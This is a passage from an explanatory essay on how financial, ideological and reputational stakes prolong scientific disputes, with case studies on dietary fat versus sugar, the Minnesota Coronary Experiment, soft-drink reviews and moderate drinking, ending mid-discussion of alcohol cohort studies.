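# Commercial, ideological and identity stakes in long scientific disputes, and in AI alignment

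## What a stake in a scientific dispute is, and how it could make the dispute last

Most scientific disagreements end when better evidence arrives, but some go on for decades despite new evidence. A common explanation is that the people and institutions involved gain or lose depending on the answer. Critics have explained disputes this way over whether dietary fat or sugar causes heart disease, whether moderate drinking is good for health, how heritable intelligence is, which school of macroeconomics is right, and whether immigration weakens support for welfare. They now offer the same explanation for disputes in AI alignment, the research problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, where many of the researchers work for the companies that sell the systems.

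A stake is something a person or institution gains or loses depending on which answer to a scientific question other people accept. Consider the question of whether children learn to read better by sounding out letters (phonics) or by recognising whole words. A publisher that sells phonics workbooks has a commercial stake, meaning a stake in money from sales, funding, salary or shares. A campaigner for traditional schooling has an ideological stake, because one answer seems to support a political or moral programme. A teacher who has taught whole words for thirty years has an identity stake, meaning a stake in their reputation, membership of a group or sense of who they are. One person can have more than one kind of stake. The teacher, for example, may also have written a whole-word textbook.

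### Where a stake can act without fraud

A stake can matter even if none of these people lies. At the workshop behind the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies bias in medical research, described a "cycle of bias" that runs from the choice of question through a study's methods and conduct to its publication. A long dispute also depends on how other researchers then judge the results and which results officials decide to act on. A stake can therefore affect a dispute at five stages: question, design, publication, judgment and policy.

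A commercial stake can influence which questions researchers ask, before they collect any data. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed studies of this influence. Of the 36 articles they found, 19 showed industry favouring research on things it could market, according to the University of Sydney (2018). Food companies can add a micronutrient to a product, but nobody owns a whole diet, and Bero reported that the research these companies fund leans towards single nutrients. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a set of projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40% examined lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% examined highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies are sound, a reader who goes by the number of papers will overestimate how much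 exercise affects health and underestimate how much food does.

It is less clear how much this skews university research as a whole. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that some studies find that ties with industry skew academic agendas, while others find no significant skew. Many of these studies rely on asking researchers, who may not notice the pressure.

A company can also influence a trial's results more subtly, through its design. A new drug will usually look better against a placebo than against the best drug already on sale. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can follow every rule of good method and still leave out the comparison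 that doctors most need.

Such choices together produce the sponsorship effect, a difference in results or conclusions between studies funded by an interested party and other studies. The standard measurement for medicine is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review of 75 papers comparing the two groups. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable conclusions was 1.34, though the reviewers rated this evidence as weaker. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies. The usual checks on method did not explain the gap, since sponsored studies did about as well on randomisation and follow-up, and better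 on blinding (keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment).

Selective sharing means passing on only those genuine results that favour one answer, so good studies can go unpublished. Bero told the workshop that, according to internal company documents on the drug gabapentin, the sponsor would publish a trial only if it showed a statistically significant benefit. By her count, seven of 19 trials for nerve pain never appeared. Some of the published papers had also replaced the outcome named in advance with one that came out significant, which is close to misconduct. Withholding a null result misleads readers in the same direction without anyone having to make a false statement.

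Identity and ideological stakes probably have most of their effect at the next stage, when people interpret the evidence. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more or less strictly according to whether its conclusion is welcome. In the best-known account of the idea, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished a wish to be accurate, which leads people to use the methods they think most appropriate, from a wish for a particular conclusion, which leads them to the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. On her account, people look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer rather than simply believing what they like, but they don't notice that their search through memory was lopsided.

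One of her own experiments, from 1987, shows the pattern. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, consumption made no such difference. The comparison with men matters because if heavy consumers doubted the article only because they already believed caffeine was safe, the men among them should have doubted it as well.

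Kunda concedes that prior belief, rather than desire, could explain most of the results she reviews, but she replies that the few researchers who tried to rule this out got similar results. Most of this work concerns ordinary people reading about science, though the legal scholar Dan Kahan, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, points to studies in which expert scientists did the same thing at least some of the time. People show less of several biases when they know, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify their judgment to others. Scientists know that critics will read their work, but this presumably helps less when the critics all belong to the same camp, a group of researchers who share a position and mostly cite, train and work with one another.

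Finally, someone has to present the evidence to regulators, courts and voters. According to the National Academies proceedings, the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton advised the tobacco industry on how to persuade people that the evidence was too weak to justify quitting smoking or regulating tobacco. One memo in the industry's archive contains the phrase "doubt is our product". Bero writes that the industry also promoted standards of evidence that required a larger estimated effect to count a harm than to count a benefit.

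The tobacco case shows why bias and delay are different. A company that wants approval for a drug needs a favourable answer, and if it gets one quickly, the result may be a false consensus with hardly any dispute, whereas a company that wants to avoid regulation can do well enough if the question is never settled. A stake can therefore prolong a dispute only if somebody profits from the uncertainty itself or there are stakes on both sides.

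### Why the stake alone proves little

An umbrella maker who predicts rain may be right, because the source of a claim is a reason to check it but doesn't settle whether it is true. Mela (2024), in *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, argues this about food research, where he thinks reviewers dismiss good papers because of who paid for them. Mela has a stake himself, since he worked for Unilever until 2019, owns shares in it and has since consulted for food companies. By his own principle, which is hard to dispute here, that stake doesn't refute his argument.

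But he goes too far when he says that any corrupting influence short of fraud should show in a study's protocol, design and analysis. The Cochrane review found a difference that the standard checks do not explain, and checking papers one at a time can't reveal unpublished trials or questions that nobody funded.

When two sets of studies reach different results, the difference does not show which set is biased. Mela gives the example of Nutri-Score, a label that grades the nutritional quality of packaged food. One analysis linked unfavourable findings about the label to industry funding. A later one found that the favourable findings came overwhelmingly from the academics who had developed the label. Food companies have a commercial stake in Nutri-Score and its developers have an identity stake, so the difference in results could reflect bias on either side or both.

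A sponsor's money can skew research in two ways. The sponsor may change what researchers conclude, which is influence, or it may fund researchers who already lean its way to do more of the same work, which is selection. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue from the history of medicine and from a formal model that selection can bias a whole research community without corrupting anyone in it. This requires only that scientists use different methods and that the profession rewards productive scientists. Those whose methods happen to suit the sponsor get more money, publish more, and come to make up more of the field.

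The distinction changes what counts as evidence. Researchers can fairly defend themselves by showing that they held a view before they were paid, but this doesn't defend the literature. Telling the two cases apart requires dates that show whether a researcher's conclusions changed after the grant or the grant followed the conclusions, and disclosure statements rarely give them.

A dispute may also last simply because the data are poor. Underdetermination means that the available data fit more than one rival theory, and it is common in nutrition. In *Disclosures in Nutrition Research*, Ioannidis and Trepanowski (2018) write that most single foods and nutrients have tiny or no effects on health, and that researchers depend heavily on observational data, from which it is very hard to infer causes. In *Are disclosures in nutrition research really any different?*, Jones and Carlberg (2018) dispute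 the claim about tiny effects but describe a related problem with sample size. Individual trials of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, have enrolled 6,000 to 10,000 people, while a diet researcher is lucky to get 100 to 300.

Poor data and stakes can together explain why a dispute lasts, because poor data make it easier for people with a stake to dismiss findings they dislike. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on whether it deters crime. After reading a single study, both groups shifted towards its conclusion, whether or not they welcomed it. When the experimenters then supplied criticisms of the methods, people applied them to the study they disliked, were more lenient with the other one, and ended up further apart. In a field full of small or observational studies, everyone can easily find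 such criticisms. Stakes can also cause poor data, if money steers researchers away from the study that would have settled the matter.

### Whether beliefs and careers are conflicts of interest

Medicine has rules about financial interests, and there is a long-running dispute over whether it should have similar rules for convictions and reputations. The usual definition of a conflict of interest, from the US Institute of Medicine, is a situation in which a secondary interest creates a risk of undue influence on a professional's main duty, and this wording does not limit the interest to money.

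In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argue for a narrow definition of "conflict of interest". They propose that a conflict is something a person could in principle get rid of, that it pushes in a consistent direction, and that its effects can spread well beyond one individual. Shares in a company meet all three criteria. A researcher's training fails the first, because the researcher can't get rid of it. The desire for fame fails the second, because people have become famous on both sides of the climate debate. They also think that using the term more broadly does harm. In the Scottish case *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005), the judge considered the tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than the unpaid experts who had spent their careers on smoking research. One analysis found that when the US Food and Drug Administration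 removed advisers for "intellectual" conflicts, each removal led to a decision that favoured industry, and that the agency had removed nobody for supporting a product.

Ioannidis and Trepanowski, quoted at length in Sharma's *Conflict Disclosures In Nutrition Research*, ask nutrition researchers to declare advocacy work and any strict diet relevant to the article, such as veganism or the Atkins diet. They also worry about diet books, a commercial stake that industry-funding rules miss. Jones and Carlberg answer that nobody suspects an exercise physiologist of bias for cycling to work. They add that a company that sells a line of food supplements and the family behind that line helped to endow Ioannidis's chair at Stanford. The nutrition scientist Marion Nestle argues for giving priority to financial stakes because all researchers have beliefs, but only some stand to profit from the result.

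So far, those who consider financial interests more important have the stronger measurements to support their view. Bero told the National Academies workshop that there was "just no evidence" that being a vegetarian matters more than financial ties. Part of the reason is that there has been less empirical research on non-financial interests. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, who want both kinds managed, acknowledge this gap in *Understanding “interests”* (2025), though they see the evidence growing.

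The test of direction also works less well than Bero and Grundy suggest. Once a scientist has built a career on one theory, any bias would predictably favor that theory, even though ambition in general doesn't favor any particular conclusion. If that scientist leads a camp, the bias would affect far more than one person.

In practice the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both would put beliefs on the record. Ioannidis and Trepanowski ask for disclosure and stress that it is no admission of guilt. Bero and Grundy suggest that members of grant panels write statements about their background and how it might affect their decisions, and that panels deliberately include opposing views. The two sides disagree about whether to call beliefs conflicts of interest, and whether doing so takes attention away from money.

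The word "stake" leaves that argument open. It covers the shareholder and the founder of a theory alike and implies nothing yet about whether either is biased. That has to come from the facts of each dispute, through three questions:

1. Was there a stake? Payments, party ties and careers usually leave records, so this is the easiest to answer.
2. Did it change the evidence or how people read it? Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies help here, as do internal documents and the dates at which people took their positions.
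3. Would the dispute have ended sooner without it? This asks about a history that did not happen, so the best available answer is an estimate. It helps to know whether a decisive study was possible at the time and who stood in its way, and whether similar disputes with equally poor data and smaller stakes ended any faster.

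## Dietary fat against sugar as the cause of heart disease

By the 1950s coronary heart disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries that feed the heart, was the leading cause of death in the United States. Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, blamed saturated fat, which is abundant in butter, cheese and fatty meat. John Yudkin, a professor of nutrition in London, blamed sugar. Both could have been right, but people who cut down on one food usually eat more of another, so the dairy and sugar industries had opposite commercial stakes in the answer.

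Keys's theory, the diet-heart hypothesis, has two steps. Saturated fat raises the level of cholesterol in the blood, and the extra cholesterol then builds up in the artery walls. Polyunsaturated fat, which is plentiful in vegetable oils such as corn oil, lowers cholesterol and so ought to protect the heart. Keys put the first step into an equation, which Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, give as:

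change in blood cholesterol = 1.3 × (2 × change in S − change in P)

S and P are the percentages of a person's calories that come from saturated and polyunsaturated fat, and the result is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If someone moves 5% of their calories from saturated to polyunsaturated fat, their blood cholesterol should fall by 1.3 × (10 + 5), or about 20 mg/dL, from a typical level of around 200.

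By the end of the 1950s there was a fair amount of evidence for two separate links, from saturated fat to high cholesterol and from high cholesterol to heart attacks. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* lists population studies that found both associations, and short feeding trials on hospital wards in which saturated fat raised cholesterol. In 1961 the American Heart Association advised people who had already had a heart attack to eat less saturated fat and a little more polyunsaturated fat. No randomised trial had yet tested whether this would prevent another attack, and some scientists warned against inferring cause from correlation.

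Yudkin had less evidence. In 1957 he argued from national statistics that sugar consumption correlated with coronary deaths at least as well as fat consumption did, though in Britain the number of radio and television sets correlated with them better than either. In 1964 he reported that a small group of men with heart disease recalled eating about twice as much sugar as healthy men. Other laboratories found that sugar raised triglycerides, a blood fat distinct from cholesterol, but few doctors then considered them a cause of heart disease.

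### Project 226

In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used internal documents to reconstruct how the American sugar industry responded to this research. The industry's Sugar Research Foundation sponsored its first heart disease project, Project 226, in 1965. It paid $6,500 (roughly $49,000 in 2016 money) for the project, a literature review by three Harvard nutrition researchers, Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare.

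The foundation also set the review's objective and supplied articles for the Harvard group to cover. Its research director, John Hickson, told Hegsted that the foundation was particularly interested in the claims against sugar, and Hegsted answered that he was well aware of this. When the review ran late, Hegsted blamed a group in Iowa that kept publishing new evidence against sugar. Each time, he wrote, "we have to rework a section in rebuttal". Hickson saw drafts before publication and told Hegsted that the review was what the foundation had in mind.

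The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed the review in two parts in 1967, with no mention of the foundation's funding or role. The review concluded that people needed to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat to prevent heart disease, and it gave sugar no important role.

According to the UCSF account, the reviewers reached this conclusion by judging studies of sugar more harshly than studies of fat. They dismissed population studies of sugar because the groups differed in too many other ways, and experiments because the doses were unrealistic, but were much more forgiving of similar weaknesses in studies of fat. They also treated cholesterol as the only blood measure that mattered, which left out triglycerides, where the evidence against sugar was strongest. People in the death penalty experiment similarly looked for faults mainly in the study they disliked.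 But we can't tell from this pattern alone whether the Harvard group disliked the sugar studies because of the money or because they already believed in the fat theory.

### Project 259

The foundation's second project, Project 259, involved new data. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz described it in *PLOS Biology* in 2017. The foundation paid for a study at the University of Birmingham in England that compared ordinary rats with rats raised without gut bacteria, to find out whether the bacteria influenced how sugar affects blood fats. Early results suggested that they did, and that sugar raised triglycerides in the ordinary rats. The researcher asked for more time to finish, but the foundation ended the funding, and nobody published the results.

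*The sugar industry's influence on policy* (Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio, 2018), a later letter to *Science*, says that the foundation failed to disclose or follow up preliminary data that strengthened the case against sugar. The Sugar Association, the foundation's successor, had said in 2017 that the study was late and over budget and that the foundation was reorganising at the time. Both accounts could be true. A sponsor that liked the early results might well have paid for a few more weeks, but an unfinished rat study would not have settled what causes heart attacks in people. Project 259 is still better evidence of influence than the Harvard review, because here the sponsor's decision determined whether some of the evidence would exist.

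### The argument over a "sugar conspiracy"

The 2016 paper became international news, and many people took it to explain why governments had spent decades warning about fat. The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) argued in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* that the story had the order of events wrong.

*Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (CUNY SPH, 2018) argues that Hegsted's group at Harvard held its view before the sugar industry paid it anything. The group had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was dismayed by the result, so the researchers had already published against a sponsor's interests. The sugar industry heard about the findings afterwards and paid the group to review the literature and elaborate on its theories.

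Johns and Oppenheimer also conclude that by the 1960s the fat theory already prevailed among scientists close to the American Heart Association and the National Institutes of Health. *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, quotes this conclusion. Feeding studies supported the fat theory, as did the Framingham Heart Study, which had followed the residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. The sugar theory had far less data and far fewer experts behind it. Food companies paid researchers in both camps, and the National Dairy Council funded key studies behind the fat theory. Journals did not then require authors to disclose such funding.

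The UCSF authors replied that Hegsted's earlier work had no bearing on whether this review was biased. They argued that the test was whether the review applied one standard to all the studies, and that scientists in the 1960s knew a review should do so. They added that they had never concluded that the review "meaningfully shaped" dietary science and policy, only that the industry may have a long history of influence.

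In their response, printed with the letter, Johns and Oppenheimer quoted what the UCSF authors had told journalists, including that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". Even the abstract of the 2016 paper says that the industry's research programme "successfully cast doubt about the hazards of sucrose". Johns and Oppenheimer also pointed out that reviews in the 1960s normally mixed published findings with the author's own opinion, so they would be surprised if the Harvard group's views on fat and sugar had not influenced its review. The documents do not show that the group would have written a different review without the sugar money.

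The UCSF paper is right that Hegsted's beliefs don't excuse a double standard. But his beliefs are relevant to what caused it, and on that question Johns and Oppenheimer are more convincing. The documents establish that the sugar industry had a stake, paid for a one-sided review and took part in preparing it, and that readers did not know. They don't establish that the payment changed anyone's mind. The case looks more like selection, in the sense Holman and Bruner describe, than bribery. The foundation appears to have found researchers who already thought sugar fairly harmless and paid them to say so at length in a leading journal.

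The heart association began its advice on fat four years before the foundation paid for the review, so the review can't have caused that advice. At most it helped to keep sugar from also being suspected as a cause of heart disease, and nobody has measured how much it helped. The sugar industry offered little defence. Its trade group said in 2016 that it was hard to comment on events of 60 years ago, and that sugar had no "unique role" in heart disease, according to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*.

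### The Minnesota Coronary Experiment

While the sugar industry was paying for reviews, Keys and his colleague Ivan Frantz were running the kind of trial the fat theory lacked. The Minnesota Coronary Experiment, led by Frantz with Keys as co-principal investigator, ran from 1968 to 1973 in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home. The US Public Health Service and the National Heart Institute funded it.

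The researchers randomly assigned 9,570 patients to one of two diets. The control diet kept saturated fat at about 18% of calories. For the other diet, cooks replaced the usual fats with corn oil and corn oil margarine, which cut saturated fat to about 9% and nearly quadrupled linoleic acid, the main polyunsaturated fat in corn oil, to 13%. The kitchens made the two diets look alike and served them in a single line from coded trays, so neither the patients nor the staff knew who was on which diet.

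The first step of Keys's theory, that replacing saturated fat with vegetable oil lowers cholesterol, held up. Among the 2,355 people who stayed on the diets for at least a year and whose records survive, cholesterol fell by 13.8% on corn oil and by 1.0% on the control diet. The second step, that lower cholesterol would mean fewer deaths, did not hold up. During the trial, 269 people died in the corn oil group and 248 in the control group. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

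Frantz and his colleagues presented some findings at a conference in 1975, and a student, Steven Broste, analysed the deaths in a master's thesis in 1981. UNC Alumni's *Did butter get a bad rap* notes that the results did not reach a medical journal until 1989, 16 years after the trial ended. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* points out that Keys was not an author of the 1989 article. The article reported that the trial as a whole showed no benefit, but it left out several analyses that the investigators had planned, including the results by age and every finding from the autopsies.

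Ramsden and colleagues recovered many of the Minnesota trial's missing records, some of them from old magnetic tapes, and published their findings in 2016. The risk of death was 22% higher for each 30 mg/dL fall in a person's cholesterol (95% confidence interval 14% to 32%). They also found files for 149 of the 295 autopsies. In these files, 41% of the patients on corn oil showed signs of a past heart attack, against 22% of the controls. In a pooled analysis of the Minnesota trial and four similar trials, replacing saturated fat with oils rich in linoleic acid did not reduce deaths from heart disease. The estimate was 13% more deaths, with a range from 17% fewer to 54% more.

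The 22% figure comes from comparing people whose cholesterol fell a lot with people whose cholesterol fell less, whichever diet they ate, so it lacks the protection of randomisation. The link between falling cholesterol and death was just as strong among patients on the control diet, and it came entirely from those aged 65 and over. Cholesterol often falls in old people who are already ill. Ramsden and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for changes in weight and blood pressure, which made little difference, but those are rough measures of frailty. The comparison between the two randomised groups is sounder, and it shows no benefit and no clear harm.

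Other critics challenged the trial itself in the BMJ's responses to *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis* (2016). Beinortas, Mahtani and Nunan pointed out that the three accounts of the trial give different numbers of participants and deaths. The researchers lost track of more than 83% of the patients, mostly because they followed people only during their hospital stays. In the thesis, smoking and being overweight were also associated with a lower risk of death, which suggests that the data contain some odd associations. Walter Willett, a nutrition researcher at Harvard, objected that the patients spent too little time on the diets and that hardly any Americans had ever eaten so much linoleic acid. Ramsden and colleagues replied that more than 13 million American adults now eat at least that much, and that the patients who stayed for a year or more still outnumbered those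 in any other trial of the question.

The critics are right that a trial in which most participants leave within a year can't rule out a benefit that takes many years to appear. But this is only a weak defense of the fat theory, because the theory's supporters thought the trial worth running in 1968, and it was the largest test the theory ever had.

### Belief, money or poor data

The delay in Minnesota is hard to blame on a company, because public agencies paid for the trial. Keys had a large identity stake in the outcome, since he had built his reputation on the theory that the trial failed to support, and Frantz reportedly said later that the investigators were disappointed with the result. Ramsden and colleagues also suggest more sympathetic reasons. The investigators may have wanted to be sure that a flaw in the trial did not explain the result, the statistical methods for this kind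 of data were new, and journals might have rejected a finding that contradicted what nearly everyone believed. No surviving document shows which of these reasons mattered most.

In the Sydney Diet Heart Study (1966–73), men who had recently had heart trouble replaced saturated fat with safflower oil, and their cholesterol fell, as it had in Minnesota. More of them died than in the control group, 17.6% against 11.8%, but the full results came out only in 2013, when Ramsden's group recovered that data too. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* found that reviews selectively cited the published trials of fat-controlled diets in heart patients. Belief in the fat theory could lead researchers to leave results unpublished and cite trials selectively, even without payment from industry.

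Overall, belief explains more of the delay than money does. The dairy industry had at least as much to lose from the fat theory as the sugar industry had to gain, yet dairy money did not stop researchers from reporting that butter raised cholesterol. The sugar industry's money came after the main medical bodies had accepted the theory. Two of the trials hardest to reconcile with the theory stayed partly unpublished for about 40 years, and the theory's founder was among those who held the data from the Minnesota trial.

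Poor data would have been enough to keep the dispute going. Heart disease takes decades to develop, people rarely stay on an assigned diet for long, and anyone who eats less of one thing eats more of another, so a trial of "less saturated fat" is also a trial of whatever replaces it. If the Minnesota results had appeared in 1974, official advisers in 1977 and the mid-1980s would have had a reason to be less confident about vegetable oil. They would have learned nothing new about sugar, because the trial was designed to test fat.

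### Who pays for reviews of soft drinks

The evidence that money affects conclusions is more direct for modern reviews of soft drinks, where researchers can compare many papers on one question. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, collected 17 systematic reviews, with 18 conclusions, on whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Two of the researchers classified the conclusions without knowing which reviews' authors had financial ties to the food industry.

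Of the 12 conclusions from reviews without such ties, 10 found that sugary drinks were linked to weight gain. Of the six from reviews with ties, five said that the evidence was insufficient or inconclusive. Reviews with ties were therefore five times as likely to find no clear link, although with so few reviews the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 19 times. The five inconclusive reviews all had ties to sugar or soft drink companies. The exception had a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which, judging by its name, had no reason to defend sugar.

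Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues admit that independent researchers have prejudices too, but they think industry bias is the more likely explanation, partly because the two largest and best trials in children later found that sugary drinks cause weight gain.

Artificially sweetened drinks make a better test, because the companies with a stake in them want different answers. A sweetener maker gains if diet drinks help people stay slim, while a sugar producer gains if they don't. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, sorted 31 reviews by who had paid for them:

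| Who paid for the review | Reviews | Conclusions favourable to diet drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetener industry | 4 | 4 |
| Competing industries (sugar and water) | 4 | 0 |
| No industry funding, or none disclosed | 23 | 15 |

Only eight of the reviews were funded by industry, but all eight reached the conclusion that suited their sponsor. If the four favourable and four unfavourable conclusions were distributed at random among the eight reviews, all of them would match the sponsors' interests about once in 70 tries. Mandrioli and colleagues counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as favourable to diet drinks, which raises the favourable totals but can't explain why the reviews funded by competitors were all unfavourable.

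The authors' own financial ties showed the same pattern. Reviews by authors with ties to the food industry reached favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 cases, against 1 of 9 for authors without them. The paper's abstract originally gave the second figure as 4 of 9, which Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), in *Correction*, corrected as a typing error that had not affected the calculations. In 13 of the 31 reviews, authors had ties that they did not disclose in the article, so the printed statements omitted more than half of the conflicts. Most of the reviews were of poor quality whoever paid for them, and checks on their methods did not distinguish the two groups.

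As with Project 226, the counts can't show whether funding influenced reviewers' conclusions or went to reviewers who already held them, but the distinction matters little to someone reading the reviews to decide what to drink.

### Where the question stands

Most researchers now accept part of each theory. Saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol, the kind that carries cholesterol into artery walls, and few dispute that LDL helps to cause heart disease. Researchers still disagree about how much people gain by eating less saturated fat, and what they should eat instead. *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health* (Givens, 2022) reviews the evidence with a focus on dairy. Most studies that follow people over time find no link between saturated fat and heart disease. A Cochrane review of 15 trials, with almost 60,000 people, found that cutting saturated fat had little or no effect on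 deaths. The review left out the Minnesota experiment because patients stayed in it too briefly on average. The British government's scientific advisers also found no effect on deaths, but they did find that replacing saturated with polyunsaturated fat prevented some heart attacks and similar events. They kept their advice to limit saturated fat to 10% of calories.

A review of 17 trials by Steen and colleagues, published in December 2025, may explain part of the disagreement because it separated people by their risk of heart disease. Eating less saturated fat made little or no difference over five years for people at low risk, but it appeared to prevent a worthwhile number of deaths and heart attacks among those at high risk, though the evidence was of low to moderate certainty. The same proportional benefit saves more lives among people at higher risk, so studies of healthy and sick populations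 could reach different conclusions without either being wrong. Five years is also short for a disease that builds up over decades, so the review does not settle whether people at low risk would benefit from eating less saturated fat throughout their lives.

In January 2026 the US government published its *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* for 2025–2030. They are stricter on sugar than earlier editions, and say that no amount of added sugar is part of a healthy diet. They keep the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories but also encourage people to eat meat and full-fat dairy, which makes the limit hard to meet. For someone eating 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat, and three cups of whole milk contain about 14.

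Some of the scientists who reviewed the evidence for the guidelines had ties to the beef and dairy industries. The advice on meat and dairy suits those industries, but the 10% limit doesn't. The advice on dairy has some independent support, since Givens reports that pooled studies generally find either no link between dairy foods and heart disease or a slightly protective one. The ties alone don't show that other reviewers would have produced different advice.

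## Alcohol industry money and the health effects of moderate drinking

On average, people who have a drink or two a day live longer than people who don't drink at all. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether alcohol is the reason. Drinks companies have a commercial stake in the answer, because a product that protects the heart is easier to sell and harder to tax. McCambridge and Mialon (2018), in *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, cite a chief executive who told an industry group that his company's research grant to an Irish university was "enlightened self-interest", because the company didn't want binge drinking to lead to higher taxes on its products.

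### The J-shaped curve and the sick quitter

A graph of death rates against alcohol consumption is usually J-shaped. Non-drinkers die at a somewhat higher rate than light drinkers, and the rate then climbs with consumption. *Alcohol* (Thelle and Grønbæk, 2024), a review for the Nordic countries' dietary advice, describes a 2011 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of several studies. In it, drinkers were 29% less likely than non-drinkers to develop coronary heart disease and 13% less likely to die of any cause.

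Nearly all of this evidence comes from cohort studies, which ask people how much they drink and then follow them for years. The best-known objection to these studies concerns "sick quitters", the many people who stop drinking because they are ill. A study that counts them as non-drinkers compares light drinkers with a group that contains a lot of sick people.

Suppose that light drinking has no effect at all, and that lifetime abstainers and light drinkers both die at a rate of 10 per 1,000 a year. Ex-drinkers die at 20 per 1,000 and make up 30% of the people who say they don't drink. The death rate among all non-drinkers is then:

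0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 per 1,000

Dividing the light drinkers' death rate by the non-drinkers' rate gives a relative risk of 10/13, or 0.77. The study would appear to show that alcohol prevented 23% of deaths when it had prevented none.

Ex-drinkers can be an even larger share of non-drinkers. In *Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data*, Srivatsa, Farkouh and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an American cohort in which 1,624 of the 3,014 non-drinkers (54%) used to drink. But ex-drinkers are probably less than twice as likely to die as lifetime abstainers. In *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality*, Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2023) estimated their risk at 1.26 times that of lifetime abstainers. With that figure, the false relative risk in the example would be 0.93 if ex-drinkers were 30% of non-drinkers,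 and 0.88 if they were 54%.

Sick quitters probably explain only part of the J-curve. Light drinkers also differ from non-drinkers in ways that have little to do with alcohol. They tend to have higher incomes, eat better, exercise more and have better dental hygiene.

Zhao and colleagues pooled 107 cohort studies, with 4.8 million participants, to see how much of the benefit remains after accounting for these problems. Only 21 studies compared drinkers with a strictly defined group of lifetime abstainers. Before adjustment, people who drank less than 25 grams of alcohol a day (about two Canadian drinks) had a relative risk of death of 0.85. Adjusting for the abstainer problem and other differences between the studies raised it to 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.01).

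Zhao and colleagues conclude that light drinking was not associated with protection against death, which is a little stronger than their results justify. Their range includes both no effect and a 15% reduction in deaths. The harm from heavier drinking is much clearer, with 19% more deaths at 45 to 64 grams of alcohol a day.

### Genes and a change of comparison group

Genetic studies avoid the sick-quitter problem in a different way. Some people inherit gene variants that make alcohol unpleasant, for instance by causing flushing and nausea, and on average they drink less. Researchers can compare people by how much their genes predict they will drink, a method called Mendelian randomization. Because people get their genes at conception, falling ill later can't change which group they belong to.

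Thelle and Grønbæk found seven such studies of alcohol and cardiovascular disease or its risk factors, and none of those that looked at coronary disease found that drinking protected against it. One study, of Chinese adults, used both methods on the same people. Men who reported drinking about 100 grams of alcohol a week had fewer heart attacks than either non-drinkers or heavier drinkers, but this difference disappeared when the researchers instead used the amount that the men's genes predicted.

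This is probably the best evidence against a protective effect, but the known genes may not separate people who drink very little from people who drink nothing, which is the comparison in dispute. Thelle and Grønbæk call the conflict between the two kinds of study unexplained, but still conclude that light drinking does no harm as far as heart attacks are concerned.

Srivatsa and colleagues tried to fix the cohort method, using 6,755 Americans aged 45 to 84 who had no heart disease at the start. They compared regular drinkers with people who had at most one drink a week, because people classed as lifetime abstainers are often poorer and many have in fact drunk in the past. They also put ex-drinkers back into the group that matched their old habits, because dropping them leaves only the drinkers who stayed healthy enough to continue. The table gives the risk of a heart attack relative to each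 comparison group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison group | Light drinkers (2–7 drinks a week) | Moderate drinkers (8–14 a week) |
|---|---|---|
| All non-drinkers | 1.04 (0.78–1.38) | 0.57 (0.33–0.98) |
| Lifetime abstainers | 0.96 (0.68–1.38) | 0.53 (0.29–0.95) |
| Occasional drinkers | 1.43 (1.02–1.98) | 0.78 (0.44–1.37) |
| Occasional drinkers, with ex-drinkers put back in their old groups | 1.46 (1.11–1.92) | 0.64 (0.38–1.06) |

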